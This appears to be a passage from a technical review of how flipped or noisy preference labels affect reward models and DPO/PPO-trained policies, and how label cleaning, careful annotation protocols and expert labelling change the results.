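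The starting model scored 17.1%, so the flips removed nearly half the benefit of training. The drop is unlikely to be chance, because three more SimPO runs on the original labels averaged 31.4%, with a spread of about 1.4 points. The unadjusted win rate fell further, from 34.8% to 24.6%. SimPO may be unusually sensitive to flipped labels because it has no reference policy to limit how far the model moves.

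The paper's own method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model's parameters change slightly. It scored 27.8% with flipped labels, better than SimPO, but this was 7.9 points below its score of 35.7% without flips, a slightly larger drop than SimPO's 7.0 points. GAPO's weighting only weakly separated correct labels from flipped ones. By the end of training, 30% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with 20% overall.

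Cho and colleagues also compared random flips with flips that depended on response length. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on HH-RLHF, flipping labels to favor shorter answers. When at least 20% of labels were flipped this way, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. They report that this did not happen with random flips.

Random and targeted label flips can have different effects even when the number of flips is the same. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the comparisons in a dataset. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the longer response still wins 56% of the time. If the same number of flips all come from pairs that the longer response had won, it wins only 40% of the time, and the labels now favour shorter responses. A training method designed for random errors may learn this bias as if it were a real preference.

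This test measured how accurate the trained policy's implied scores were on held-out pairs. Nobody judged the policies' responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether they became shorter or worse. The artificial bias also favored shorter responses, while annotators usually prefer longer ones. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested label noise only at the reward model stage. Their reward model adds up a small number of non-negative features. With 40% label noise, it was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model with 10% to 20% noise. They also trained a policy with PPO against a reward model of this kind. The policy won 50% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 22%, but they describe no added label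 noise in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether the noise tolerance carries over to a policy.

### Does the policy lose more than the reward model?

The table lists the results for ordinary training methods, leaving out those designed to resist noise.

| Study | Method | Policy size | Labels before flipping | Noise added | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DPO | 770 million | Gold model | 5% to 50% | Ten more points of noise cost under 10 points of win rate below 30% noise, and 20 to 30 above 40% |
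| Dubois and colleagues | Best-of-N | 7 billion | Simulated annotators | 0%, 17.5%, 25%, 35% | Win rate turns down at high N from 25% flips |
| Zhang and colleagues | PPO | 3 billion | Not specified | 0%, 30% | Win rate of 74.3%, then 48.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, helpfulness | 3 billion | Public preference data | 0%, 20%, 40% | Wins 80%, 77%, 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, harmlessness | 3 billion | Public preference data | 0%, 20%, 40% | Wins 65%, 63%, 61% |
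| Zhang and colleagues | DPO, summaries | 3 billion | Public preference data | 0%, 20%, 40% | Wins 51%, 40%, 29% |
| Cho and colleagues | SimPO | 7 billion | UltraFeedback | 0%, 20% | Length-adjusted win rate of 32.1%, then 25.1% |

The noise rates aren't directly comparable because Gao and colleagues started from a gold model's labels, which were correct by definition, while most of the other studies added flips to labels that already contained errors. The win rates also come from different judges and opponents. No policy in the table has more than 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that leading developers train.

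Most of these teams measured either the policy or the reward model, but Zhang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues each measured both at the same flip rates. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF was 68.1% without added flips, 66.5% at 20% and 60.0% at 40%. The model therefore kept 91% of its lead over chance at 20% flips and 55% at 40%.

The DPO policy lost less on helpfulness. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate was 86% with no flipped labels, 83.5% with 20% flipped and 78.5% with 40% flipped, so it kept 93% and then 79% of its lead over 50%. Accuracy and win rate are measured in different units, so only the larger difference, at 40% flips, deserves much attention. That difference may arise because a policy can improve by learning broad tendencies, such as answering more fully, while the accuracy test also includes close pairs that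 depend on finer distinctions.

Harmlessness wins followed a similar pattern, falling by four points in all. The loss and tie figures are doubtful. Losses fell from 24% with 20% of labels flipped to 9% with 40% flipped, while ties rose from 13% to 30%, so the paper may have swapped the two figures for 40%.

Summarization was much more sensitive to flipped labels. At 40% flips, the policy lost 36% of comparisons and won 29%. The paper gives no reward model accuracy for summaries, so it is unclear whether the labels were harder to learn from or the policy made worse use of them.

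PPO seems to magnify the damage from flipped labels, whereas DPO reduced it. If accuracy falls steadily between 20% and 40% flips, a reward model trained with 30% flips would be about 63% accurate and keep nearly three quarters of its lead over chance. The PPO policy in the appendix lost 25.6 points of win rate at that flip rate, while DPO's share of wins on helpfulness fell 10 points at 40% flips. Distribution shift is a likely reason, since only PPO scores new responses during training. The two results come from separate experiments that may have used different opponents, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

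The DPO results also differ sharply from one another. Zhang and colleagues' policy won 70% of helpfulness comparisons after 40% of the HH-RLHF labels were flipped, which would mean 45% of the labels were wrong if a quarter of the originals already were. In the Google experiments, the win rate fell by 20 to 30 points for every ten points of added noise and was below 50% when the labels were random (50% noise), so at 45% noise it was probably no higher than about 65%.

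The choice of β could explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 instead of 0.5, so a small margin can move the policy much further. In the earlier two-response example, the ideal policy at 45% noise produces the better response 60% of the time when β is 0.5 and 88% of the time when β is 0.1. A developer who tunes β on noisy labels may therefore recover some of the benefit of cleaner labels, in which case an experiment that holds β fixed would overstate the value of cleaning.

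### Judges that share the labels' faults

In the Google experiments, the same gold model supplied the labels and scored the policy. If it had learned a bias from the original human labels, such as favoring long answers, it would also have given the policy higher scores for that bias. Flipping labels weakens both such biases and the useful part of the training signal, so some of the measured harm may come from the policy learning less of the bias.

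AlpacaFarm used both simulated and human judges to evaluate PPO policies trained on its noisy simulated labels. According to the simulated judges, which were the same kind as the annotators that produced the labels, PPO raised the win rate against Davinci003 from 36.7% to 46.8%. According to the human judges, the win rate was 44% for the starting model and 43% for the trained policy.

The simulator still ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did, so simulated judges can be useful for comparing methods even when they misjudge the size of an improvement. However, the value of cleaner labels depends on that size. None of the teams trained a policy on structured noise and then had people judge its responses, a combination that matters for real annotation.

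## Removing or correcting suspect labels

Wrong labels are harder to find in an existing dataset than in a flip experiment, where the researchers know which labels they flipped. Several teams have used models to pick out suspect pairs, then removed them, reversed their labels or given them less weight. Cleaning usually changes more than label accuracy, so any improvement in the policy afterwards may have other causes as well.

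### Finding suspect pairs

The simplest way to find suspect labels is to use a single AI judge. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) had GPT-4o score the two responses in each pair from 1 to 10, in random order. They treated a label as suspect if the rejected response scored higher. Checking the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF cost about $350. A second human judgement of every pair would cost about $8,000 at the five cents per judgement that Liu and colleagues paid their annotators.

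Reward models trained on a dataset can also help detect suspect labels in it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged their margins on every pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. This happens when many similar pairs outweigh a single label. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one," the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average margin is −5.86.

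Yeh and Li also took a vote among six public reward models that had done well on RewardBench and ranged from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model votes against a label if it scores the rejected response above the chosen one. One version flags a pair when at least four of the six models vote against its label, and a stricter version requires all six.

Some rules screen for poor prompts or responses without using the label. One keeps the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model gives the most topic and task tags, a rough measure of complexity. Another keeps 6,000 prompts with varied tags. A third measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. If it doesn't help, the response probably doesn't answer the prompt.

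A detector trained on the same data can't find mistakes that most annotators share. In the earlier example of convincing invented facts, an ensemble that learned to prefer those facts would flag the 30% of labels on those pairs that were right. Reversing every flagged label would fix the errors elsewhere but make every label in that fifth of the dataset wrong, so the noise rate would fall only from 25% to 20%. Outside judges can do better if they don't make the same mistake.

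Close pairs are difficult for any detector. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that one label per pair isn't enough to identify flips reliably. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally common and the true margin is d, even the best test is wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Even if the detector is given the exact margin, the test is wrong 25% of the time at a margin of 1.1, as in the bread example, and 48% of the time at a margin of 0.1.

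### Remove, flip or soften

A developer can discard a flagged pair, reverse its label or soften it. Softening, as in conservative DPO, puts a weight of 1 − α on the recorded label and α on its reverse. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 reverses the label. At 0.5, the pair trains the reward model to give both responses the same score. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the published version of the ten-model study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried setting the weight on the recorded label to σ(average margin). This gives the label in the studying example a weight of 0.3%, which practically reverses it. In another pair, where both responses ask a would-be runner what kind of running or program they want, the average margin is 0.0027, so the weight is 50%.

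The best way to treat flagged labels depends mainly on the detector's precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong labels and 10% of right ones. The table shows how much information remains per original pair. As before, the measure assumes random errors and counts a clean label on a near-even pair as 1.

| True noise rate | Precision | Leave alone | Remove flagged pairs | Flip flagged labels |
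|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73% | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Removing or flipping the suspect labels more than doubles the information in the noisy dataset. In the cleaner dataset, removal gains almost nothing, and flipping does real harm because 70% of the labels it reverses were right. As a rule of thumb, flipping is better than removal when precision is above about 70%, and removal is better than doing nothing when precision is above about 30%.

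### The lowest fifth of HH-RLHF

Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by average margin, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on held-out pairs. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the other six were useful. When the team flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and retrained, accuracy rose to about the level reached with ordinary data.

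This is weaker evidence of mislabelling than it appears. Flipping gives these pairs the labels the ensemble predicts, and a reward model trained on the ensemble's predictions should do reasonably well whether or not the original labels were mistakes. Some of the original labels may be minority opinions. If three in four annotators prefer response A to response B, a quarter of the labels on such pairs will favour B, and those labels will tend to have negative margins.

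A check with GPT-4 is more convincing. On held-out pairs, GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% among those with margins near zero and 95.6% among the 500 with the highest. If GPT-4 was right, flipping would be correct for 84% of the lowest 500 labels but only 46% of those with margins near zero. Flipping should therefore be limited to labels with the most negative margins.

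In the full training runs, Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest 10% of labels. The ordinary reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than those trained on corrected labels when tested on the original held-out labels, but not when tested on labels from GPT-4. The researchers conclude that its advantage came from fitting the annotators' noise. The ordinary model's accuracy also declined after about 4,500 training steps, while the accuracy of those trained on corrected labels held steady, so stopping earlier would have given some of the benefit of correcting labels.

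The team then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies with PPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared each with a policy trained against the ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per category.

| Treatment of labels | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest margins flipped | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| All labels softened by margin | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

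Flipping labels made a large difference to harmlessness and none to helpfulness, which may be because the harmlessness labels contained more errors. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the HH-RLHF test sets, its judgments differed from 38% of the harmlessness labels, compared with 24% of the helpfulness labels on responses from Anthropic's initial model. PPO settings may also matter. The earlier report describes running PPO without a KL penalty, and the policy trained against the ordinary reward model drifted rapidly late in training. A KL penalty might have prevented some of the same harm that cleaning the labels did.

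### HH-RLHF relabelled by GPT-4

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4's judgements to clean HH-RLHF, mostly by relabelling pairs. They started from 76,256 training pairs, fewer than half of those in the dataset. They kept the pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with the original label, apparently with the labels reversed. They removed only 5% of pairs, most of which were ties. The rest were 634 pairs with toxic responses, plus 548 with two identical responses and 54 with an empty one, both of which a short script could have found.

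The team trained two models with DPO on both versions of the data. Starling-34B, a public reward model, scored the policies trained on the cleaned version 0.3 to 0.8 higher. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, those policies' responses would be preferred 57% to 69% of the time. But Starling-34B was trained on AI feedback, and the test prompts came from sets that GPT-4 had cleaned in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that training on GPT-4's preferences raises scores from a reward model trained on similar preferences, but not whether the original crowdworkers would have preferred the new responses.

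### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li made the broadest comparison, a benchmark of 13 cleaning methods called PrefCleanBench. For each method, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the chosen responses, trained it further with DPO and scored its outputs with a gold reward model that wasn't among the six voters. The table gives the average gold scores.

| How pairs were selected | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
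|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Margin, same-data ensemble | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Margin, same-data ensemble | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six outside models | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six outside models | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
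| Majority of outside models | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of outside models | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Predictability of chosen response | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Predictability gap in the pair | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
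| Predictability gap in the pair | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing pairs that a majority of the outside models rejected gave the best score on every dataset, but the gain was 1.29 on HH-RLHF and only 0.14 on UltraFeedback. These scores have no natural unit, but eight training algorithms scored between 4.24 and 6.00 on uncleaned HH-RLHF, so the gain from cleaning that dataset was about three quarters of the gap between the best and worst algorithms.

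Yeh and Li tested majority removal on four other base models, which gives some idea of how stable the results are, although they didn't repeat runs with different random seeds. Across all five models, the gain was between 0.7 and 1.4 on HH-RLHF and between 1.4 and 2.7 on SafeRLHF, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The change ranged from −0.07 to +0.14 on UltraFeedback and from −0.31 to +0.33 on HelpSteer2, so cleaning made no consistent difference to either. When a second gold model was used for scoring, the UltraFeedback score fell slightly after cleaning, from 0.563 to 0.560.

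Majority removal also raised the gold score in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset. With CPO, a relative of DPO, the score on HelpSteer2 instead fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31. With KTO, which learns from individual responses rather than pairs, the score on SafeRLHF fell from 3.83 to 3.37.

Flipping suspect labels usually hurt. The benchmark tests five detectors with both removal and flipping on the four datasets, giving 20 comparisons. Removal scored higher than flipping in 16. Removal beat no cleaning in 13, while flipping beat it in only three, one of them by 0.005.

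Label accuracy alone can't explain the SafeRLHF results. The pairs that all six models reject are a subset of those that a majority rejects. Yet removing only the unanimously rejected pairs nearly halved the score, to 3.27, while removing all pairs rejected by a majority raised it to 8.48. Three of the 13 methods scored close to 3.2 on this dataset, possibly because their policies learned a different way of handling harmful prompts, which the gold model scored much lower.

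### What else the cleaning changed

Yeh and Li also report win-tie rates, the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the cleaned policy's response or called a tie. Counting ties makes cleaning look better than it is. If two policies are equally good and the judge calls a tie 40% of the time, each has a win-tie rate of 70% against the other. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates of at least 58%, although the gold score fell for ten of them. Even the failed CPO run had a rate of 70.5%.

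For methods that needed a removal rate, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result. For same-data margins on HH-RLHF, the four scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, so the main results list 6.33. The scores rise and fall with no clear trend, so chance probably explains a good deal of the variation, and choosing the best of four counts some of it as improvement. The average gain across the four rates is 0.12, compared with 0.33 at the best rate. The majority vote has no removal rate to tune, so its result doesn't have this problem.

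Cleaning also changed the supervised fine-tuning data. Each policy first learned to imitate the chosen responses in its own version of the dataset, so removing a pair also removed a possibly bad example, and flipping a label replaced the chosen response with the rejected one. Some of the gain may therefore come from better fine-tuning examples. A run that cleaned only the pairs used for DPO would separate this effect from that of better preference labels.

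Removing pairs also shortened training, because every run went through its data once. The rule that keeps 6,000 complex prompts discards about 96% of HH-RLHF without using the labels, yet it raised the score by 0.72, more than half the gain from the majority vote. Better prompts or fewer training steps can therefore produce much of the improvement that one might credit to cleaner labels. Removing the same number of pairs at random would show how much of the gain comes from shorter training.

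The outside reward models also reflect the other preference data they were trained on, and one is far larger than the policy. Using them to remove labels from HH-RLHF raised the score by 1.29, while using margins from models trained on HH-RLHF itself raised it by an average of 0.12. Part of the difference may come from better detection of real mistakes, and part may come from moving the dataset away from what the crowdworkers liked and towards what recent public reward models score highly. The gold model is also a recent public reward model, so its scores can't be used to separate these explanations.

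### Why flipping helps in some studies and hurts in others

Wang and colleagues flipped the 10% of labels with the lowest margins, where GPT-4's verdicts suggest high precision. The same-data method in PrefCleanBench flipped between 10% and 40%, which at the upper end includes many close pairs. Precision also depends on how many errors a dataset contains, as in the table of hypothetical detectors. This fits the benchmark's results on HH-RLHF, a noisy dataset, where flipping the labels that all six models rejected gave 6.84 and removing those pairs gave 6.28. (Skywork, another reward model developer, also reused rejected pairs by flipping them.)

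Flipping a label fixes a pair only if the label is the only thing wrong with it. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses were often generic or invented, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Flipping a correct label adds an error, and flipping any label leaves a poor prompt in the data. Removing the pairs avoids both problems.

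Pairs with two bad responses cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to report when both responses in a pair were harmful, and classed 903 of the 2,307 pairs in the HH-RLHF harmlessness test set as toxic. A reward model can still learn which response is less harmful from a corrected label on such a pair. But in PrefCleanBench, the policy was also trained to imitate the newly chosen response. Wang and colleagues changed only the reward model's labels, which may be another reason flipping worked for them.

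Yeh and Li suggest that a vote is also more likely than a single judge to remove pairs in which both responses are harmful. A single judge forced to choose keeps such a pair about half the time, while six models tend to split, which makes removal more likely. But if six models voted at random, at least four would reject the label only 34% of the time, so a majority vote would remove fewer of these pairs than a single judge. The vote's advantage must have another cause, such as more accurate reward models.

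### Correcting labels during training

Some methods decide which labels to distrust while the model is training. Pan and colleagues apply optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost, to single responses labelled good or bad. The cost of matching the label on response i with the reward model's prediction for response j is

cost(i, j) = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + loss(label_i, prediction_j)

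where z is a fixed numerical representation of a prompt and response. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar in meaning and the label fits the prediction. Standard optimal transport has to match every label. This version matches only a set share, roughly one minus the estimated noise rate, and the most expensive labels drop out of the training step. A "bad" label on a response that closely resembles well-scored responses is a likely candidate.

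With 20% of the labels flipped, the method reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.089 to 0.057 on SafeRLHF and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. There is much less evidence on real noise, because the team trained on three datasets in which Cleanlab had flagged only 1% to 6% of the labels, and treated the unflipped labels as correct. The team didn't train reward models on HH-RLHF or SHP, where Cleanlab had flagged far more. The method also assumes that correct labels agree with those on similar responses, so it would keep any error that annotators make consistently.

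The gains for policies were mostly small. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning against the new reward model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model gave safe responses to 74.5% of the attacks in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, compared with 72.7% for a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. With 2,000 test cases, a difference this small could be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues instead give each pair a weight during DPO. Training uses the label as given at a weight of 1, ignores the pair at ½ and reverses the label at 0. The weight stays at 1 unless the policy's margin clearly contradicts the label. They tested this method, RW-DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, alongside a similar method from *PLC-DPO* (2026). The table gives win rates, judged by a public reward model, against ordinary DPO trained without added label flips.

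| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both methods seem to cancel all the harm from flipped labels. Robust DPO, the corrected loss described earlier, did not, even when given the true flip rate. Yet neither method was good at finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only 30% to 31% of them, and at most half of its flags were correct. That precision is too low for flipping labels, and the method mostly reduced the weight of suspect pairs rather than flipping them. PLC-DPO's corrections, recalculated from the finished policy, fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Detection therefore can't explain most of the benefit. Both methods may help by limiting the influence of pairs that are hard for the policy to fit, whether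 or not their labels are wrong.

*PLC-DPO* reports that summing each pair's suspicion score over all of training detects flipped labels better than checking only at the end. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher score than an unflipped one 73% of the time. By the end of training, the policy may have memorized some of the wrong labels, which would hide them from a final check.

These methods also flag questionable labels that nobody had deliberately flipped. On 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs, an outside reward model rejected 22.9% of the labels, and PLC-DPO's suspicion scores predicted fairly well which ones. *RE-PO* (2025) describes an UltraFeedback prompt that asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen response gives the right number but then adds a long series of unrelated problems and wrong answers. The method estimated about a 4% probability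 that this label was correct.

The "no flips" column comes closest to measuring the value of correcting real errors. In that column, the two methods raised the win rate by 3 to 4 points over ordinary DPO, although their accuracy on clean preference labels fell slightly.

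## What more careful and more expert labelling adds

Cleaning starts from existing labels. A developer can also pay for better labels from the start, by giving annotators more guidance and better tools or by hiring people who know the subject. The benefit is hard to measure because a more careful project usually also collects different prompts and responses, and discards pairs where nobody can decide which response is better.

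In OpenAI's 2019 summarization project, labellers worked with little supervision and came to favour summaries that the researchers thought were poor. For the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. The summaries improved, but the models were also larger, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the supervision.

### Three levels of care

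Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closer to a controlled test. Their team at Skywork AI was assembling 40 million preference pairs from public sources and wanted to know which part of its human labelling mattered. The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs in three ways:

- With basic labelling, they saw only the conversation and the two responses.
- With guidance, they also saw notes from a language model on the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge that particular pair.
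- With the full protocol, they also had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots, but the final judgement had to be their own.

| Labelling | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting reward model) | 71.0 | |
| Basic | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With guidance | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three sets contained different pairs so that annotators couldn't rely on memory. Before the trial, the team trained a reward model on each set, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from basic labelling is within that range, and the further 0.7 points from guidance is barely outside it. The 2.1-point gain that came with search and other tools is too large to be explained by the choice of pairs.

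The team also checked how often other labelling methods gave the same labels as the full protocol. People working without language models matched 81% of those labels on objective pairs and 76% on subjective ones. If the full-protocol labels are right, these annotators have noise rates of 19% and 24%, similar to the rates implied by annotator agreement in older datasets.

Moving from basic labelling to the full protocol may therefore have removed about 20 points of label noise, and it raised the benchmark score by 2.8 points. In Wu's experiment, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The models and tests differed, so the close match is partly luck, but both results suggest an effect of a few points.

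Better labels may not account for all of the 2.8 points. The project gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, and annotators discarded any pair they couldn't decide, such as two responses that asked the user to clarify a vague question in different words. Annotators with better tools may have kept different pairs. Several of the benchmarks also test whether a reward model can recognize correct facts, mathematics or code, and a search engine and a code check help most with these. The gain might be smaller on a test of tone or style.

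### Human labels as examples for machine labels

People labelled only a small part of the Skywork data. Language models labelled many more pairs, after seeing up to eight similar pairs that people had labelled. Better human labels could therefore improve the reward model by improving the machine labels.

In a separate comparison, the average score rose by only 0.1 points when language models filtered new pairs without human examples. Human labelling raised it 2.3 points above the starting model, and using the human labels to guide the language models added another 0.9. Those two gains add up to the 3.2 points in the table, so the full protocol's result seems to include the gain from better machine labels.

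Without human examples, language models matched 75% of the full-protocol labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones. With human guidance and similar examples, they matched 93% and 84%, higher than people achieved without AI tools. The reference labels came from the same annotators who supplied the examples the models were given, so this doesn't show that the models are better judges than people.

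The difference grew over eight rounds of data collection:

| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The Skywork team also trained on a further 12 million uncurated pairs, and the resulting model was no better than the starting model. Random errors alone can't explain this, because a pair with a 25% chance of a wrong label still carries a quarter of the information of a clean one, so 12 million of them should help a great deal. More likely, the public labels shared consistent errors, or the model had little left to learn from the prompts and responses.

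Flipping the labels of rejected pairs added four points by the eighth round when people had guided the filtering. Without human guidance, it lowered the score at seven of nine checkpoints. The precision of the flips may explain the difference. In a later stage of the project, people agreed with 92% of the flips chosen by two reward models, one of which was trained only on human-verified pairs. They agreed with only 57% to 61% of the flips chosen by older Skywork reward models. By the rule of thumb from the cleaning studies, flipping labels is better than removing pairs only when precision is above about 70%.

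The final 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. A version also trained on pairs from the 14 million that curation had rejected, with their labels flipped, averaged 88.6. Some of that gain may come from the extra prompts and responses rather than from the corrected labels.

### Policies trained against the Skywork models

The team trained two policies with reinforcement learning, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen 2.5 7B, using two of its older reward models and two of the new ones. It then averaged each policy's scores on four benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers.

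| Reward model | Reward model's benchmark average | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting policy) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, 8 billion parameters | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better policies for both Llama and Qwen. Between the worst and best reward models, each extra point on the reward model benchmarks came with about 0.6 points for the Llama policy and 0.4 for the Qwen policy. At that rate, the 2.8 points from more careful labelling would add one to two points to the policy's score.

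That estimate is rough because the reward models differed in much more than how carefully their data was labelled. The new ones had 26 million training pairs, while the older Skywork dataset had about 80,000, and some used different base models. The policy training prompts also came from the same pool as the new reward models' data, which may have given those models an advantage. An experiment to isolate the effect of careful labelling would train one policy against the reward model built from basic labels and another against the reward model built from labels produced under the full protocol.

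The paper's human evaluation tested the reward models, not the policies. On a private test set, the new 8-billion-parameter model agreed with human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The comparison didn't include the older Skywork models, so it doesn't show how much the new model improved on them.

### Experts and crowdworkers

A careful annotator may still lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The Skywork team found that its annotators couldn't judge some mathematics and coding problems on their own. It found that language models with tools were faster and more reliable on such pairs, and for some pairs it saw paid specialists as the only alternative to these models.

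In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid specialists $250 an hour to help build a test set for models that judge answers to questions about images. For exam questions in 30 subjects and for mathematics problems, the researchers paired a response that reached the right answer with one that didn't. The specialists then checked the reasoning behind the right answers and found flaws in 40% of the samples.

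Someone who only compared the final answer with an answer key would have missed those flaws. Catching them might not have changed the label, since a right answer with faulty reasoning is usually still better than a wrong answer. The more likely harm is that a reward model would learn to reward bad reasoning. The 40% figure is not an estimate of crowdworkers' error rate, because the researchers removed the flawed samples and no crowdworkers judged the same ones. Expertise can also be expensive. A five-minute judgement at $250 an hour costs about $21, or 30 times Skywork's highest estimate for a pair.

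In the HH-RLHF and Reddit comparisons described earlier, researchers and hired labellers judged the same pairs, but neither team trained a second reward model on the researchers' labels. The agreement rates therefore don't show how much the better-informed labels would have improved accuracy. Expertise also doesn't remove disagreement, since the specialists in mental health and dietetics agreed with one another about as often as OpenAI's labellers did.

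The value of a group's labels also depends on whose preferences the reward model has to predict. Skywork trained one reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers, averaged 61.7 across the benchmarks, while the model trained on the best dataset averaged 69.4. But the Arena-trained model scored highest of all on the one benchmark made from Arena votes. If a developer wants to please that kind of user, replacing those users' votes with expert labels could make the reward model worse.

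When several people label the same pair, their level of agreement is also informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement among four annotators in MultiPref to measure how strong each preference was. With this information, a reward model matched an ordinary one's RewardBench accuracy using about 30% fewer pairs. Four labels for each of 70% of the pairs is 2.8 times as many labels as one for every pair, so this saves money only if the extra labels already exist or new pairs are expensive. The relabelling arithmetic under random flips supports the same conclusion. Response time was not a useful substitute for agreement, possibly because annotators also had to give written reasons.

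### Weaker models as inexpert annotators

Researchers can also study expertise by letting a small model play the inexpert annotator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They trained a much stronger model on the weak model's labels and another copy on correct ones. Their main measure was

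performance gap recovered = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

where the student is the strong model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Much of the harm from an inexpert annotator therefore disappeared without any correction. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident predictions raised recovery to nearly 80%. GPT-4 did particularly poorly, however, on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward model. The added loss term did not work there, according to *Weak to strong generalization*, OpenAI's web summary of the research.

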